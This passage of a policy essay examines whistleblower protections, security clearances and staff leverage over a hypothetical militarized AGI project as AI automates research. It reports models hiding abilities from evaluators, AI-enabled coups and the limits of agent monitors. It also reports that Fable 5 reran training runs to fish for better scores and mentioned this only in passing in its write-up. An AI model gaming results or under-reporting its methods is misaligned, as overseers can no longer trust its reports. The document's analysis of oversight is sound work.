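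Courts will hear some constitutional claims, but these are hard to win. Abdelmoniem El-Ganayni, a physicist at a nuclear laboratory in Pennsylvania, lost his clearance in 2008 after publicly criticizing American foreign policy and the FBI. He sued, claiming that the government had punished him for his speech and religion. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that it could hear such claims. But he lost, because deciding whether his speech was the real reason would have meant reviewing the Energy Department's security judgment, which courts may not do under *Egan*.

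Congress has forbidden agencies to withdraw a security clearance in retaliation for a protected disclosure. An employee can appeal within the agency and then ask a panel of inspectors general to review the case. The panel can recommend a remedy, but the head of the agency decides whether to provide it. In a militarized AGI project, that official might be the person who wanted the employee removed.

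### Secrecy agreements and protected disclosures

People who receive a clearance agree in writing not to reveal classified information, even after they leave the job. Those with access to the most sensitive intelligence usually also agree to submit their writing for review before publication. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former intelligence officer's profits from a book he published without review, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book contained secrets. Giving national defense secrets to a reporter can bring up to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act, which has no exception for disclosures in the public interest.

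Resigning in protest would therefore be less useful to colleagues and the public than it is at a private lab. A researcher who left over a hidden danger could announce the resignation but might not be able to describe the danger. Rotblat was in this position when he left Los Alamos in 1944.

Secrecy agreements must state that they do not override the right to report wrongdoing to Congress or to an inspector general, who investigates waste, lawbreaking and danger inside a federal agency. A statute also protects most civil servants from retaliation, but it does not cover the policy-making posts in the new Schedule Policy/Career.

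A separate law protects contractors' employees who report misconduct to an inspector general, a member of Congress, or a manager responsible for investigating it. If the government doesn't act on a complaint about retaliation, the employee can eventually sue the contractor. Intelligence agencies have their own rules, under which employees can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to pass a credible complaint to the intelligence committees in Congress.

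The inspectors' independence has limits. The Secretary of Defense can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating sensitive operational plans or intelligence matters if national security requires it, but Congress must be told. President Trump dismissed that inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025. A federal judge found the dismissals unlawful that September but did not reinstate them.

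Whether the law protects someone who discloses a safety concern depends largely on the phrase "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which appears in the laws for both civil servants and contractors. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that an AI researcher could always meet this standard, because experts disagree widely about how likely an AI disaster is and when it might happen. She favors protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. It is also unclear whether the existing statutes cover an agency's internal dissent channel, so she wants Congress to state explicitly that they do.

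New legislation has only partly dealt with this. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI workers who report certain violations or security weaknesses, but other dangers they report must still be "substantial and specific". If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, protects lab employees responsible for managing the most serious risks, but a state law would be a weak defense for someone accused of revealing federal secrets.

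Scientists who accept a military commission come under different rules. Federal law protects members of the armed forces who take complaints to Congress or an inspector general, but their usual remedy for retaliation is an internal investigation and a correction to their records. They generally can't sue for damages. An officer may also face a court-martial for using "contemptuous words" against the President or the Secretary of Defense, while a civilian engineer who said the same thing would risk, at most, losing a job and a clearance.

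### An engineer who thinks a safety test was skipped

Suppose an engineer works for a contractor on a secret Pentagon AGI project. Before the team connects a new model to a military network, another group is supposed to test whether the model hides its abilities from evaluators. The engineer never sees any results, and the general in charge approves the connection for Friday.

The engineer may not know whether the group skipped the test or kept the results within its own compartment. Asking could look like an attempt to learn things the engineer has no need to know. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would reduce this problem by requiring a safety case before the project gave a model access to new systems. Someone would have to show the results to the board, even if the engineer never saw them.

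The engineer's manager is the obvious first person to tell. The contractor law protects this conversation if the manager's duties include investigating misconduct. The manager may know that the test took place, which would resolve the concern. If not, the manager can raise it with the general's staff, but may hesitate to annoy the company's only customer.

The engineer could then go to the Pentagon's inspector general through a secure channel. The engineer would have a much stronger claim to protection if a federal regulation required the test, because the contractor law protects reports of a broken rule related to a defense contract. The engineer would not then have to prove that the model was dangerous. If the test was only the project's custom, the engineer would have to rely on the vaguer standard of a substantial and specific danger. Either way, an investigation could take months, and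 the connection is due on Friday.

A member of Congress might act faster. Members of the armed services committees can call the Secretary of Defense and ask whether the test took place. The engineer would have to give any classified details to people cleared to hear them, in a secure room. A question from the committee that controls the project's budget might be enough to make the general wait, though Congress can't directly order it. This is probably the engineer's best chance of stopping the connection lawfully, but it depends on finding a member who understands the problem and has time for it that week.

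The contractor could not lawfully fire the engineer for any of these reports, even if the general found out and wanted to retaliate. But security officials could suspend the engineer's clearance while they investigated something else, such as an unreported foreign trip. The contractor could then no longer give the engineer secret work, and might let the engineer go without mentioning the reports. The engineer could challenge the suspension, but by the time anyone ruled on the challenge, the model would have been on the network for months.

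Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the engineer would have a better chance of delaying the connection. The board would have to approve the model's access to the network in advance, so a missing test should delay access automatically. The engineer's power to stop a training run would not clearly apply, because the model has already finished training. A project that copied the plan would need to extend that power to deployment so that an engineer could also halt a model's connection to weapons.

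A commissioned officer in the same job would have the same access to Congress and the inspector general, but might also be personally ordered to connect the model. If no law or regulation required the test, the order would probably be lawful, and refusing it could lead to a court-martial. A law requiring the test would give the officer a much stronger reason to refuse, and the contractor's engineer would no longer have to prove that an AI system nobody fully understands is a "specific" danger.

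## Automated research and the leverage of technical staff, 2025 to 2026

Until recently, a general who wanted a model connected to a military network needed a person to do it. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use software and work through many steps on its own, could now do this instead. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that such systems could remove a restraint that has applied even to dictators, who have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse. A leader with a workforce of AI systems loyal only to that leader would not need their cooperation.

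Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write about seizures of power, but their reasoning also applies to disputes inside a militarized AGI project. Staff can restrain the project only while it needs them. As AI takes over research, it weakens two of the conditions for a staff check, leverage and knowledge, because a threat to leave loses its force and fewer people see what the project is doing.

Commanders have always looked for replacements when scientists object, but until now the replacements were people, who might object for the same reason, as other physicists did in 1943. Copies of an obedient model would not share a profession's loyalties.

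### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a way to estimate how much of the company's research and development AI performs. By this estimate, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the measured work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

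*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part in it. Because a model was in effect rating its own contribution, the exact level is doubtful. The rise since February is more informative, if Anthropic rated both months the same way.

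OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, the 46 percent figure is not the share of OpenAI's research that agents were doing.

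In October, the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 the harder task of inventing a training method. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

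That test covered one invention, and both companies have since released stronger models. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that even the newer models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks. At the end of 2026, a general could use AI for much of a research team's routine work, but probably could not replace the whole team.

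### An illustrative walkout

An illustrative calculation shows why the share of work done by AI matters. Suppose all the work is interchangeable, AI does a share *a* of it, and a fraction *q* of the staff leave. People do 1 − *a* of the work, so if nobody covers for those who left, *q* × (1 − *a*) of it stops.

| Share of work done by AI | Work that stops if a fifth of staff leave | Work that stops if everyone leaves |
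|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 26% | about 15% | 74% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 2% | 10% |

A walkout by a fifth of the staff would stop about 15 percent of the work (0.2 × 0.74) at Anthropic's August figure of 26 percent automation, but only 2 percent at 90 percent automation, which a general might barely notice.

The last column is hard to believe, though, because it implies that at 90 percent automation the project would continue at nine-tenths of its former pace with nobody left to choose its goals or check its results. The calculation also counts every task that Claude leads as work done without people, although people still supervise those tasks.

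### A few people at a bottleneck

The steps in research depend on one another, so some people's work matters much more than their share of the hours suggests. In an earlier report, also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) noted that a failure at any step can hold up the rest. It expected the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

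To continue the illustration, suppose a project has 1,000 staff and AI does 90 percent of the work. Five of the staff can tell whether a reported improvement is real, and the project adopts nothing they haven't checked. All five are already working at full capacity when three resign. The project can then check only two-fifths as many results, so its progress falls by 60 percent until it replaces them. Two hundred resignations among the other staff might slow it less. The first calculation would put the loss from the three resignations at 0.003 × 0.1, or 0.03 percent, of the work.

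Faster AI can even make a delay at the bottleneck matter more. If a research cycle takes five days of coding and five days of work that only people can do, instant coding would cut it from ten days to five, so output could at most double. Thomas Kwa of METR applies this limit to gains from AI coding, although some of his colleagues dispute his modeling. A one-day refusal by the people doing the remaining work would lengthen the old cycle by 10 percent and the new one by 20 percent.

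There is good evidence that people still hold such positions. At OpenAI, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over six months needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced, and people still decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The more expertise a person brought, the more work Claude did per instruction. An expert's departure could therefore reduce the agents' output too. If agents' work depended entirely on the person directing them, losing a fifth of the staff would stop a fifth of all the work, however much of it AI did.

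Epoch AI's test suggests that checking results is one of the bottlenecks. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described some of these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing. Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result. A general who relied on such write-ups would not know whether the research was succeeding.

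This need gives the staff more leverage over decisions about improving a model than over decisions about deploying it. A general who wants a more capable model has good reason to keep people who can tell whether an improvement is real. But if the general is in a hurry to deploy, an inflated safety result may be convenient, and there may seem to be no need for anyone to check it.

### How long the bottleneck might last

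Research judgment may not stay scarce. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice compared well with the researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People are most likely to choose badly at difficult points, so the result may overstate Claude's ability, but the improvement took only five months.

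Outside evidence also suggests that bottlenecks have not yet held back the labs much. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Judgment about goals and safety could still become a bottleneck later, as AI takes over more of the other work.

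The scarce resource might also be computing power, which OpenAI expects to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. That would shift leverage from the researchers to whoever allocates the computers. In August, when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, the computing power assigned to them for one kind of training fell by 59 percent in a week. Increases for other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. A general facing a walkout could similarly move agents and computers from less urgent work to keep the priority project going.

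Even a lasting bottleneck would leave most of the staff without leverage. A general can more easily reward, watch or isolate five people than a thousand, and can train officers to replace them. If those five share the general's aims, the other 995 may have no effective way to object.

### Fewer human witnesses

Staff who lose leverage could still expose a dangerous decision if they knew about it, but automation also reduces what they see. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. One automatic system checks actions before agents take them, and it blocked about 0.002 percent. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, but only about 50 of those go to people. These systems check for dangerous behavior by agents, so they might not flag an agent that was faithfully following an official's improper instructions.

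People may also learn less from one another. By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. Researchers were taking fewer technical problems to colleagues. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. Asking an agent for help probably saves time, but an engineer who does so doesn't tell a colleague what the project is working on. Even without an order to compartmentalize, staff could end up nearly as isolated as they would be under one.

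Automation creates a new source of evidence, because agents' transcripts can record work in far more detail than a person can remember. One engineer allowed to search them might learn more about a project than hundreds of Oak Ridge workers knew about theirs. But managers control access to the transcripts, and a general could limit it to a few trusted people.

Outside evaluators can fill only part of the gap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could still disclose that redactions had occurred and share its main conclusions, but a classified project might not allow even that. METR also interviewed roughly 15 employees, and a project with a much smaller staff would give evaluators fewer people to question.

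Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar instead suggest designing AI systems that refuse to help with a coup and auditing them for hidden loyalties. Models that reliably refused would restore some of the restraint that human workers once provided. But the Pentagon might treat such training as a supply chain risk, which the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic probably allows. Someone would also have to write the rules for refusal and make sure later training did not remove them. As long as that work needed people, they would have unusually important leverage.

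### Conditions set while staff are scarce

Another reply to the argument from replaceability is that staff can turn temporary leverage into lasting rules. The physicists' 1943 bargain with Groves lasted, but he still needed them when the date for military commissions arrived. Their case therefore doesn't show that a promise will last once the people who obtained it are no longer needed.

How long a rule lasts probably depends on who can change it. Google's managers could drop their limits on weapons because the limits were only company policy. Congress put civilian control of atomic energy into a statute, and that control long outlasted the scientists' campaign for it. If a statute required a safety case before deployment, a general could not cancel the requirement, even if every engineer who had asked for it had left.

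Such a statute would still need someone to notice a violation. If only the general and a few agents knew that a test hadn't taken place, the statute might have no effect. It would be stronger if it also required a minimum number of people to examine the test results, gave them access to the agents' records, and let them report directly to a body that could stop the deployment. This would keep human witnesses in the project even when the project no longer needed their labor.

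Frontier lab staff seem to have used little of their current bargaining power to obtain such terms. The signers of the July 2026 letter, for example, attached no conditions to their own work. If AI's share of research keeps growing as it did at Anthropic between February and August, lab staff may not have long to use that power.

### Evidence that could decide the question

Experiments could show whether experts remain hard to replace. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. People using Fable 5 matched the eight-hour Opus 4.6 result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot was small, covered one task, and did not test whether the people were necessary.

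METR or others could repeat the study with each new model, adding groups of less experienced people and agents working alone. The argument from replaceability would look much stronger if novices or unaided agents came to match the experts, and the bottleneck reply would look much stronger if the experts kept a large advantage while AI did more of the work. The tasks would have to include choosing research goals and judging safety evidence, because success at speeding up a script is little evidence of skill at either.

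Labs could also compare how long similar teams took to recover after losing a specialist in 2024 and in 2026. Shorter recovery times for every role would suggest that specialists had become easier to replace, but if the work still stopped when people in a few roles left, those roles would appear to be bottlenecks. The comparison would need care, because people may be more likely to leave a project that is already slowing down.

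Neither kind of evidence would show whether written rules still hold once technical staff are no longer scarce. The best test would be a dispute in which staff invoked a formal right against something their managers badly wanted, at a time when AI could have done their jobs. There may not be a clear case yet, since Claude was not doing any of Anthropic's measured research work entirely on its own in August 2026.
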